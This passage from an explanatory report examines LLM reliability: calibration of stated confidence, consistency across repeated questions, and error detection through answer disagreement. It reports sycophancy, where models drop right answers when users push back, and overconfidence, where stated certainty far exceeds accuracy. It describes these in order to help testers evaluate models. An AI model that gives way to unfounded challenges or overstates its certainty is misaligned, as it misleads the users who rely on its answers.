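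An OpenAI model showed a much wider gap on a far harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they had already been solved or were badly stated. The model's forecasts for the other 87 implied about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine.

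| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. But its stated chances were useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, or 24%, compared with 7% of the rest. These figures are rough because it solved only nine problems in total. The model also chose the problems itself, which favours those whose difficulty it had underestimated, and it stated its chances before attempting them rather than after finishing an answer.

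Not all of OpenAI's models are overconfident. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs, and almost all were worst calibrated when most confident. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a calibration error of 0.008 at its highest confidence level.

None of these tests covers the GPT-6 models. Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience test covers them but doesn't take stated confidence into account. Users therefore can't assume that a stated confidence of 95% means the same from GPT-6.2 Sol as it does from GPT-5.6 Sol.

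### The effect of training and reasoning

Post-training can damage calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI tested the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters A to D. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, as the theory of pre-training predicts, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* cites later research in which post-training also pushed the confidence percentages that models state towards certainty.

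Human preferences may be partly responsible for overconfidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined the comparisons of replies that developers use in post-training and found that people were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty. Rewards for guessing also encourage overconfidence.

But training that rewards calibration can improve it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained to state well-calibrated confidence. After training, most of its wrong answers came with low stated confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

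The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. *ConfidenceBench* provides the cleanest comparison because it tested GPT-5 at three effort levels. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

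| | Right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |

The Brier score was better at standard effort than at low effort, but the low-effort score varied by about 0.016 between runs, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. High effort brought no further improvement. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got fewer answers right than GPT-5 but was better at judging which of their answers were right.

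Michael and colleagues found a bigger difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models. In the test about age at death, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six chat models. GPT-4o scored 0.085 and o3 0.029. Reasoning models also rounded their confidence to convenient numbers less often. But the models differ in much more than reasoning, and the task suits a model that can work through the probabilities step by step. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, o1 and o3-mini also reasoned at length, but still stated over 90% confidence while getting most questions wrong. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite another benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which training models to reason could make them worse at abstaining.

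A higher effort setting may be worth choosing for accuracy, but users have little reason to trust a confidence percentage more because the model took longer to give it.

### How readers respond to confidence

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead if readers misjudge how sure it is. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people became better at judging how often the models were right and which answers to believe.

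*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedging affects what people do. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The gain seems to have come from participants following fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

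Zhou and colleagues found that people relied heavily on answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. This matters because the models they tested seldom hedged unless asked to. When the models were asked, an average of 47% of the answers they marked as confident were wrong.

These experiments used models or invented systems from 2024 or earlier. The findings about readers should stay accurate for longer than findings about models, although people who use ChatGPT every day may now read its caveats differently or skip them.

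### The cost of hedging everything

These results support more hedging, but only if the hedges fall mainly on wrong answers. Suppose ChatGPT gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it hedges on 30, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, a reader can check those 30 and find most of the errors. If it hedges on all 100, the reader has to check everything or nothing, and will probably learn to ignore the warning. o3's result on *Humanity's Last Exam* shows that calibration scores can improve even when hedging is this indiscriminate, because stating lower confidence reduced its calibration error without showing which answers to doubt.

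A model that withholds answers when its confidence is low also withholds some right ones. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had models list the information needed to answer a question, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average reached 0.9. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, GPT-5.5's wrong answers fell from 10.5% of all questions to 8.7%, but its right answers also fell, from 89.5% to about 83%. It withheld about three and a half right answers for each error it avoided, so the method is worthwhile only when an error does more than three and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good, as could easily be true for a question about a drug dose.

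Across all 11 models, about two-thirds of the questions a model declined to answer were ones it would otherwise have got right. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the small and much older Mistral 7B scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 on this test, which suggests that the questions no longer separate strong models from weak ones.

### Which requests for confidence are useful

A confidence percentage is most useful for deciding what to check first. Someone with twenty facts to verify can ask ChatGPT for a percentage beside each one and start with the lowest. A single figure for a long answer is much less helpful because it doesn't show which claims are doubtful. Asking "Are you sure?" is worse still, because the reply gives no figure to compare with later results.

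A prompt that asks for a confidence score should explain the scale, as in *ConfidenceBench*, and its wording should then stay the same, because small changes can alter the stated confidence without changing the answers. Han and colleagues found that o3 was underconfident on simple arithmetic problems: its stated confidence averaged 84%, but it got 97% right. When they also asked it to explain its confidence score, the average rose to 90% and the calibration error fell from 24 to 9, although o3 never gave the explanation.

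Users need to know how often ChatGPT is right on similar questions before they can treat its stated confidence as a probability. If 82 of 100 answers marked "about 98%" are correct, the next such answer has roughly an 82% chance of being correct. This correction may not apply to other subjects or a new model. It also doesn't help users tell which answers are more reliable if almost all of them are marked 98%. In that case, asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree can be a better guide.

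Sánchez recommends asking for evidence instead of confidence when a claim matters. He distinguishes a citation, which is a pointer the model supplies, from a *receipt*, which is a pointer someone else can follow to a particular document and verify. A user can ask ChatGPT for the exact sentence that supports each claim, then look for it in the source.

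## Testing whether the same question gets the same answer

A user who asks ChatGPT the same question on Monday and Friday may get two different answers, each with a stated confidence of 98%. Testers can measure how often this happens by repeating questions, and they don't need an answer key. But they have to know what else could have changed between attempts.

### Why answers vary

| Cause | Can a user remove it? |
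|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens (sampling) | Not in the app, which has no temperature setting |
| Small numerical differences on the server | No |
| A different model or effort level | Yes, by choosing the same ones each time |
| Silent updates | No, but asking every question within a day or two reduces the risk |
| Changing search results | Partly, by telling ChatGPT not to search and checking replies for links |
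| Earlier messages, memory and custom instructions | Yes, by starting a new chat with memory and custom instructions off |

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same question should produce the same reply, though replies can still differ. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues, 2025) recommends a temperature close to zero for teaching. Setting the temperature generally requires an API, the connection programmers use, because apps such as ChatGPT don't offer the option.

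*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every number to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

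A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service. To keep its processors busy, the software may split up the additions differently for a small batch than for a large one, so the model's scores for the next token can differ slightly between quiet and busy times. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different token.

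Thinking Machines found that a language model's reply can vary with the other requests processed in the same batch, which users can't control. Identical batches give identical results, so the company ruled out a common explanation for the variation in replies, that processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Suiche (2025) reports in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* that 1,000 identical requests in the company's experiment produced 80 different outputs. The software developer Simon Willison points to code that the company released to fix the problem. It can help people who run an open model themselves, but ChatGPT's users can't install it on OpenAI's servers.

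Earlier messages in a chat can have a much larger effect. In *Evaluating the Application of ChatGPT in Outpatient Triage Guidance*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) first entered patients' symptoms one after another in the same chat. ChatGPT treated each new patient's symptoms as "updated symptoms" and merged them with earlier ones, so the researchers started again with a new chat for every question.

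Silent updates are harder to rule out. To limit this risk, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) collected all the replies for *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* within two days. A user can also check for updates by repeating the same questions every month. If answers from different months agree less often than answers from the same day, something has changed, but it could be the model, its settings or the pages it finds.

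### How to run the test

A library considering ChatGPT for its enquiry desk could test it on 50 of last year's enquiries. Staff would paste each question, word for word, into five new chats with the same settings. They should decide on the number of repeats beforehand, because it is tempting to stop once a few answers agree.

Asking a question five times will often miss occasional changes in the answer. If ChatGPT gives a different answer one time in ten, all five replies will match 59% of the time. Ten replies will all match 35% of the time, and thirty only 4%. But asking 50 questions five times each usually tells you more about consistency across questions than asking 10 questions 25 times each, because extra replies to one question provide little information about the others.

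Staff then write four paraphrases of each question, check that the meaning has stayed the same, and ask each one once. Chen and colleagues produced their paraphrases with software but chose the final ones by hand. Questions that offer a choice also need a version with the options reordered. If a visitor asks whether bus 4, 9 or 12 stops at the library, staff should also try "12, 4 or 9" and record the bus number, not its position in the list.

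Before comparing replies, staff need a rule for what counts as a change. "The library opened in 1923" and "It has been open since 1923" differ only in wording. Answering "No" to "Is the library open on Good Friday?" and "Yes" to "Is it closed on Good Friday?" is also consistent. A different date, price or recommendation counts as a change, and so does an answer that replaces "I don't know". If a reply only leaves out a detail, staff can record an omission instead of a contradiction.

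Chen and colleagues sorted replies by whether they supported a claim, rejected it, partly supported it, took no position or missed the point. They had to read each reply to the end, because about 3% of ChatGPT's replies began with words such as "Yes, it is true" and then explained why the claim was false. For longer answers, the best method is to compare the few claims a reader would act on.

The results for paraphrases need a baseline, because some paraphrased questions will get different answers from sampling alone. Only the disagreement beyond what identical wording produces is due to the rewording.

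### Three measures of consistency

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of all possible pairs of replies that agree:

*pairwise agreement = pairs that agree ÷ all pairs*

Pairwise agreement is the share of reply pairs that match. Five replies make ten pairs, so if four replies say 1923 and one says 1932, six pairs match and pairwise agreement is 60%. Two stricter measures are the share of questions that get the same answer every time and the share that get a correct answer every time. The table shows all three measures for a test of four questions.

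| Five replies to one question | Pairwise agreement | Alike every time | Correct every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Right four times, wrong once | 60% | No | No |
| The same wrong answer five times | 100% | Yes | No |
| Five different wrong answers | 0% | No | No |
| **Whole test** | **65%** | **50%** | **25%** |

Nine of the 20 replies are right, so ordinary accuracy is 45%.

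Two models with the same accuracy can have very different consistency. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of being right on every question, and its attempts are independent. Another is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. If each question is asked five times, the first model will get all five right on about 59% of the questions (0.9⁵), and the second on 90%. If each question is asked only once, both will score about 90%, so the test won't show the difference. A user who asks again will often notice the first model's errors, but not the second's if it repeats the same wrong answer.

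Any comparison has to use the same number of attempts for each model. With ten attempts instead of five, the first model's share falls from 59% to 35%, while the second's stays at 90%.

If ChatGPT gives the same answer every time to 45 of the library's 50 questions, the observed share of consistently answered questions is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 79% to 96%. The calculation uses the 50 questions rather than the 250 replies because replies to the same question are not independent.

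### How often early versions of ChatGPT changed their answers

Studies from ChatGPT's first years found a lot of variation in its answers to repeated questions. In March 2023, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about 122 misconceptions about security and privacy, such as the belief that any website using HTTPS is trustworthy. Over five attempts, it took the same position on 70.5% of them. It also correctly rejected 70.5% on the first attempt, but only 58.2% on all five. If each answer had an independent 70.5% chance of being correct, it would have rejected only about 17% all five times, so most of its answers, right or wrong, were fairly stable.

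Rewording the questions made ChatGPT less consistent. Across the original question and four paraphrases, its position changed on 45.1% of the misconceptions, compared with 29.5% when the wording stayed the same. It rejected 45.9% of the misconceptions in all five wordings.

In the same month, OpenAI released the version that Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and Berger (2023) tested in *ChatGPT as a tool for User Story Quality Evaluation*. A user story is a short description of what someone wants from a piece of software. ChatGPT judged 11 stories on seven criteria in each of three runs, and its verdict was the same every time in 61% of the 77 cases.

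In early 2024, Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT 52 descriptions of symptoms in Chinese and asked which hospital department should see each patient. GPT-3.5 ranked the same department first in all three chats for 59.6% of the descriptions, and GPT-4 did so for 71.2%, though the difference could be due to chance. The two versions' top choices matched only half the time. Some of that disagreement must come from each version's own variation, but a patient who asked again after an upgrade could easily have been sent to a different department.

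Nagamori and colleagues found a wide gap between accuracy and consistency on multiple-choice questions from Japan's 2023 examination for dietitians. The "Precise" mode of Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, averaged 66% correct and would have passed. But when the researchers asked 30 of the questions ten times each, it answered only about 10% of them correctly all ten times. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, varied less but averaged 43%.

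OpenAI has since replaced all these models in ChatGPT, so the rates say little about the current product.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on bird flu

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, tested newer models on 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, based on Reddit discussions. They asked, for example, whether the virus can pass from mother to infant through breastfeeding. They put each question to both models 30 times, then did the same with five reworded versions of it, getting 5,400 replies in total.

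To compare so many long replies, the researchers used a program that turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The researchers then used *cosine similarity*, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely the lists matched, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

| | Same wording | Reworded versions |
|---|---|---|
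| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.968 | 0.966 |

These scores look high partly because of the scale. The researchers added 1 to each similarity and divided by 2, so two unrelated texts with a similarity of 0 would score 0.5. GPT-5's 0.932 corresponds to an original similarity of 0.864 and does not mean that 93% of its replies agreed.

GPT-5 also appears more consistent when the wording changes than when it stays the same, which would be strange. The likely reason is that the researchers averaged the 30 replies to each reworded version before comparing the versions. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual replies. Dalla Pria and colleagues acknowledge that this can raise the scores. If replies to each reworded version varied as much as replies to the original question, the effect can be estimated:

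*similarity of individual replies ≈ similarity of averages × (1 + 29 × 0.864) ÷ 30*

The similarity of the averages was 0.924 before rescaling, so the formula gives about 0.80, or 0.90 on the rescaled range. As expected, that is lower than GPT-5's score for identical wording.

Embeddings can also miss a small change that reverses the advice. Two long replies about feeding freeze-dried snacks to cats could match in almost every sentence but disagree on whether the snacks are safe. In the main analysis, the researchers removed *stopwords*, common words that carry little meaning by themselves, and standard lists of these often include "no" and "not". The researchers also ran the analysis with stopwords left in, but a single score for a whole reply could still hide a contradiction.

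The reworded versions asked the models to reason in particular ways, such as step by step or by updating a prior belief, so they were not ordinary paraphrases. The results suggest that both models covered much the same topics each time. The study did not measure how often the advice changed, which would require comparing the claims in the replies, and it did not test whether those claims were true.

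### Google's Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, counted right answers instead of comparing texts. Their test, which Google published in November 2026, contains 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that have different names, order or layout. The right answer can differ between variants, so the test measures whether a model is right every time rather than whether it gives the same answer.

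The researchers ran each task six times. For each one, they calculated the chance that four runs picked from the six would all be right:

*chance of four out of four = ways to pick four right runs ÷ ways to pick any four runs*

There are 15 ways to pick four runs from six. If five of the six runs were right, only 5 of the 15 picks contain no error, so the chance of picking four right answers is 33%. A family's score is the product of these chances for its four tasks, which is the chance of getting 16 right answers out of 16. A single error in 24 runs therefore cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

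| Model | One try | Same task, 4 out of 4 | Whole family, 16 out of 16 | Whole family at low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 63.1% |

These are the five best models, and the first three columns of results show them at their highest tested effort. They scored 96–98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to get all 16 answers right. GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT users, dropped from 75% on one try to 26% on all 16, even at high effort.

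A drop like this is partly to be expected, since 16 attempts give more chances to fail than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 right on about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure was 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few tasks. Requiring it to get the same task right four times instead of once lowered its score by only 0.3 points. It therefore resembles the model that is always right on most questions and always wrong on the rest, and repeating a question would seldom expose its mistakes. Luna was much more erratic, and the same requirement lowered its score from 75% to 61%.

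Changing the details was a better way to find errors. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors in just one of the four tasks. Someone who tried only one of the other three tasks could easily have concluded that the model had mastered the skill. The library therefore has good reason to use part of its test for varied questions instead of more repeats.

At low reasoning effort, the GPT-6.2 models lost about 18 points, while GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images, and misread images accounted for about 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. GPT-6.2 Astra got 16 out of 16 on about 97% of the text-only families and 89% of those with images.

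These scores don't measure how often the models make mistakes in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so the test is harder than a random sample of simple questions. They also ran the models without search or other tools, and the tasks test perception and simple reasoning more than knowledge of facts.

People working without tools solved 91% of the original tasks on one try, although the researchers had already dropped tasks that more than one of four people failed. The people tested did not repeat the tasks or try the variants, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

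### Answers that change under challenge

Asking a model "Are you sure?" gives it no new information, so a reliable model should keep a right answer and change a wrong one only if it finds the mistake. Researchers call the tendency to give way to the user *sycophancy*. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts changes in both directions. *Regressive* sycophancy turns a right answer into a wrong one, and *progressive* sycophancy turns a wrong answer into a right one. A single rate of changed answers would mix the two.

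Their combined effect on accuracy is

*accuracy after the challenge = a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × r*

where *a* is the accuracy before the challenge, *b* is the share of right answers that become wrong, and *r* is the share of wrong answers that become right. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 answers right. If a challenge spoils 10% of its right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones, it loses nine right answers and gains three, so accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. At 90% accuracy, a challenge has to repair wrong answers at nine times the rate it spoils right ones just to break even. The more accurate the model, the more likely it is that challenging every answer will do harm.

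Recent experiments differ in how often challenging a model's answer corrected an error. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that models abandoned right answers when challenged without any argument, but didn't correct wrong ones when challenged this way or simply asked again. It cites earlier work in which asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy and ChatGPT often failed to defend a right answer against invalid arguments.

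*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect of challenging a model's answer depends on how much the model can write before it answers again. When models had room to reason, a challenge with no new information could help them correct themselves, but only as far as they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Other experiments might have found so few corrections because they kept replies short, but differences between the models or questions could also be responsible. The finding suggests that users would do better to ask ChatGPT to work through the question again before answering than to demand a yes or no.

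The kind of challenge also matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* includes challenges in which the user simply disagrees, proposes another answer, adds a justification, cites a journal article or claims to be an expert. When the model's first answer was right, the researchers had a language model invent a wrong alternative with convincing but incorrect support. *SPINE* (2026) tests sustained pressure over several turns. A model that keeps its answer after one "Are you sure?" may still change it when the user persists or cites a false source.

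The library can add a challenge to its test by sending "Are you sure?" after the first reply in one set of chats and "Please answer the question again" in another. The neutral request shows how many answers would change without a challenge. Staff then compare how many right answers became wrong, and how many wrong answers became right, in each set. A third set can include a wrong suggestion, such as "I don't think that's correct. The library opened in 1932." This resembles a visitor arriving with a mistaken belief, and may be the most useful of the three for an enquiry desk.

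## Using disagreement between answers to find errors

When a model has learned a fact well, one answer usually has a much higher probability than the others, so repeated attempts agree. When it is guessing, several answers have similar probabilities and the attempts vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the difference with two unfinished sentences. A model gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", because Messi appears in so much of its training text, but many occupations are about equally likely after "John Smith is a".

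Variation between answers can therefore be a sign of an error even when the user doesn't know the right answer. Several methods use this idea. Majority voting picks the most common answer, SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a reply, and semantic entropy measures how much the answers to a question vary.

### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting for problems with a single final answer. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering and sampled 40 replies to each problem. A program then extracted only the final answer from each reply and returned the most common one.

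Google's PaLM-540B was given a problem about a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and had to find the distance between the stops. When it always picked the most likely token, it answered 40 because it didn't subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled replies subtracted in different orders and both reached the correct answer, 25. Replies that reason correctly agree with each other more often than replies with mistakes, which tend to be wrong in different ways.

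On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM-540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of GPT-3. The first five or ten replies produced most of the gain. Giving more weight to replies to which the model assigned a higher probability did not help (74.1% for PaLM-540B), because these probabilities barely distinguished right replies from wrong ones.

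Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote over five independent replies will be right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 replies 85% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same votes will be right 32% and 15% of the time, so more replies make the result worse. (With more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the errors are scattered.)

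*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this happened to small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. Neither agreement among the first few replies nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens showed which problems would benefit from a vote.

### SelfCheckGPT

A biography or a product history has no single final answer to vote on. SelfCheckGPT instead checks each sentence of a reply against other replies to the same prompt. In the original experiment, Manakul and colleagues first had GPT-3 write a passage at temperature 0, then sampled 20 more passages at temperature 1. For each sentence in the first passage, they asked a language model whether each of the 20 samples supported it, yes or no. The score is

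*sentence score = ("no" answers + ½ × unclear answers) ÷ number of samples*

If 16 of 20 samples do not support the sentence "He was born in Leeds", it scores 0.8. A higher score means the sentence is more likely to be false.

The test used 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles, mostly about people. Human graders marked 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as entirely invented, 33.1% as partly wrong and 27.0% as accurate. The researchers ranked the sentences by each method's score and calculated the share of false sentences among the highest-ranked ones, averaged over all possible cut-offs. This average was 93.4% for SelfCheckGPT and at best 87.5% for GPT-3's own token probabilities. A random ranking would have scored 73.0%.

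The random score is high because GPT-3 made so many errors. In a harder version of the test, the method had to find the entirely invented sentences in passages that also contained some truth. It scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for a random ranking. A current model makes far fewer errors than GPT-3, so a larger share of the sentences flagged in its replies would probably be true.

The full method requires software, but a user can easily approximate one of its simpler versions by hand. That version finds the word in each sentence that appears least often in the other samples, and it scored 85.6 without asking a model to compare anything. A user can instead generate a few more replies and look for names, dates and figures that appear in only one of them. A few replies may be enough, since using four samples instead of 20 reduced the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages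 and the human grades only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Computing it over a model's exact words counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, which exaggerates the model's uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by grouping answers by meaning before computing entropy.

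Their method samples ten answers to a question at temperature 1. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Finally, the method calculates the entropy from the probability of each group. A simpler version, for models that don't reveal their probabilities, uses the share of answers in each group:

*semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (share × ln share)*

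Suppose someone asks ten times when the local library opened. Seven answers give 1923 in various wordings, two give 1932 and one gives 1913. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is

*0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80*

The unit is the *nat* because the formula uses natural logarithms. The table compares this result with other ways ten answers could fall into groups.

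| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |
| All the same and all wrong | 0 |

The highest possible score depends on the number of answers. Four answers that all differ would score only 1.39, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, life sciences and maths questions with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time (an AUROC of 0.790). Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning had an AUROC of 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.698, although the prompt included worked examples.

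For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. A language model turned each claim into questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions, predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

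Grouping answers can cause false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question. Whether such a difference matters depends on what the user needs to know.

### When every answer is the same and wrong

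The main weakness of all three methods is that they miss errors the model makes consistently, as the last row of the table shows. Ten identical wrong answers win a majority vote, support one another in SelfCheckGPT, and have a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They tested Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of larger models' errors.

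Semantic entropy separated varying errors from right answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 (0.5 is chance). On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54. Some scores were below chance because right answers sometimes vary a little, while self-consistent errors, by definition, do not. Asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors. This method does not depend on comparing repeated answers, so self-consistent errors also seem to be harder for the model to recognise.

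### How closely consistency tracks truth

Experiments have produced different results on how well consistency predicts accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that an answer to a maths problem was more likely to be right when more replies agreed on it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, reported no direct relationship between consistency and accuracy. They put 100 Chinese questions about maternity and infant care to GPT-3.5, five times each. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.32 for multiple-choice questions and 0.42 for written answers.

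These correlations are weak, with consistency accounting for about 10% and 17% of the variation in accuracy. The formula for scoring consistency may have lowered the correlations, because it gives the same score, 0.8, to four answers of A and one of B as to three of A and two of B. Li and colleagues suggest that their result differs from SelfCheckGPT's because they used specialist medical questions, while SelfCheckGPT's passages were about well-known people.

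Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, argue that a good model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. They tested 26 models on 3,000 questions whose answers should have been in the training data and 3,000 that the models could not have learned to answer. The second set covered future events and details about invented people, such as their birthplaces.

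After a model answered a question, the researchers tested its consistency by putting that answer into 20 multiple-choice questions, each with three other plausible answers and an "unsure" option. They then counted how often the model chose its original answer again.

| | Right answers | Wrong, answer in training data | Wrong, answer not in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 62% | 24% |
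| Llama 3 70B, chat version | 94% | 78% | 59% |

On questions it could not have learned to answer, GPT-3.5 came fairly close to the ideal of choosing at random among the five options, which would give 20%. It repeated its wrong answers much more often on the other questions. When it repeated an answer on those questions, the answer was right about 74% of the time, compared with 40% when it changed its answer. Repetition was therefore useful evidence that an answer was right, but about a quarter of the repeated answers were wrong.

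Across the 26 models, those that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong. The correlation was 0.81 when the prompt contained no example questions. Larger models were more consistent in both cases, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors persist as models grow.

These studies seem to conflict largely because they contain different kinds of error. Checking for disagreement works best on obscure facts, where many wrong answers are about equally likely. It works badly in at least four other situations.

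- **Common misconceptions.** If the training text often repeats a false belief, the wrong answer can be the most probable one every time. Asking for reasoning first may not help. In the test of common misconceptions by Şenol, 11 models gave wrong answers to an average of 12.8% of the questions when they answered directly and 13.1% when they reasoned first.
- **Outdated or mistaken sources.** Old pages in the training text, or a mistaken page that every search finds, can produce the same wrong answer each time.
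- **False premises.** Ten replies may differ in their details and still all accept the same false premise. The results for invented people suggest that the details will often vary, but Llama 3 70B chose its answer again 59% of the time even on questions it had no way of answering.
- **A preference for one option.** Li and colleagues found that swapping the first two options in multiple-choice questions changed which answers GPT-3.5 gave. A model that favours the first option can be consistently wrong until someone changes the order.

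### Asking a model from another company

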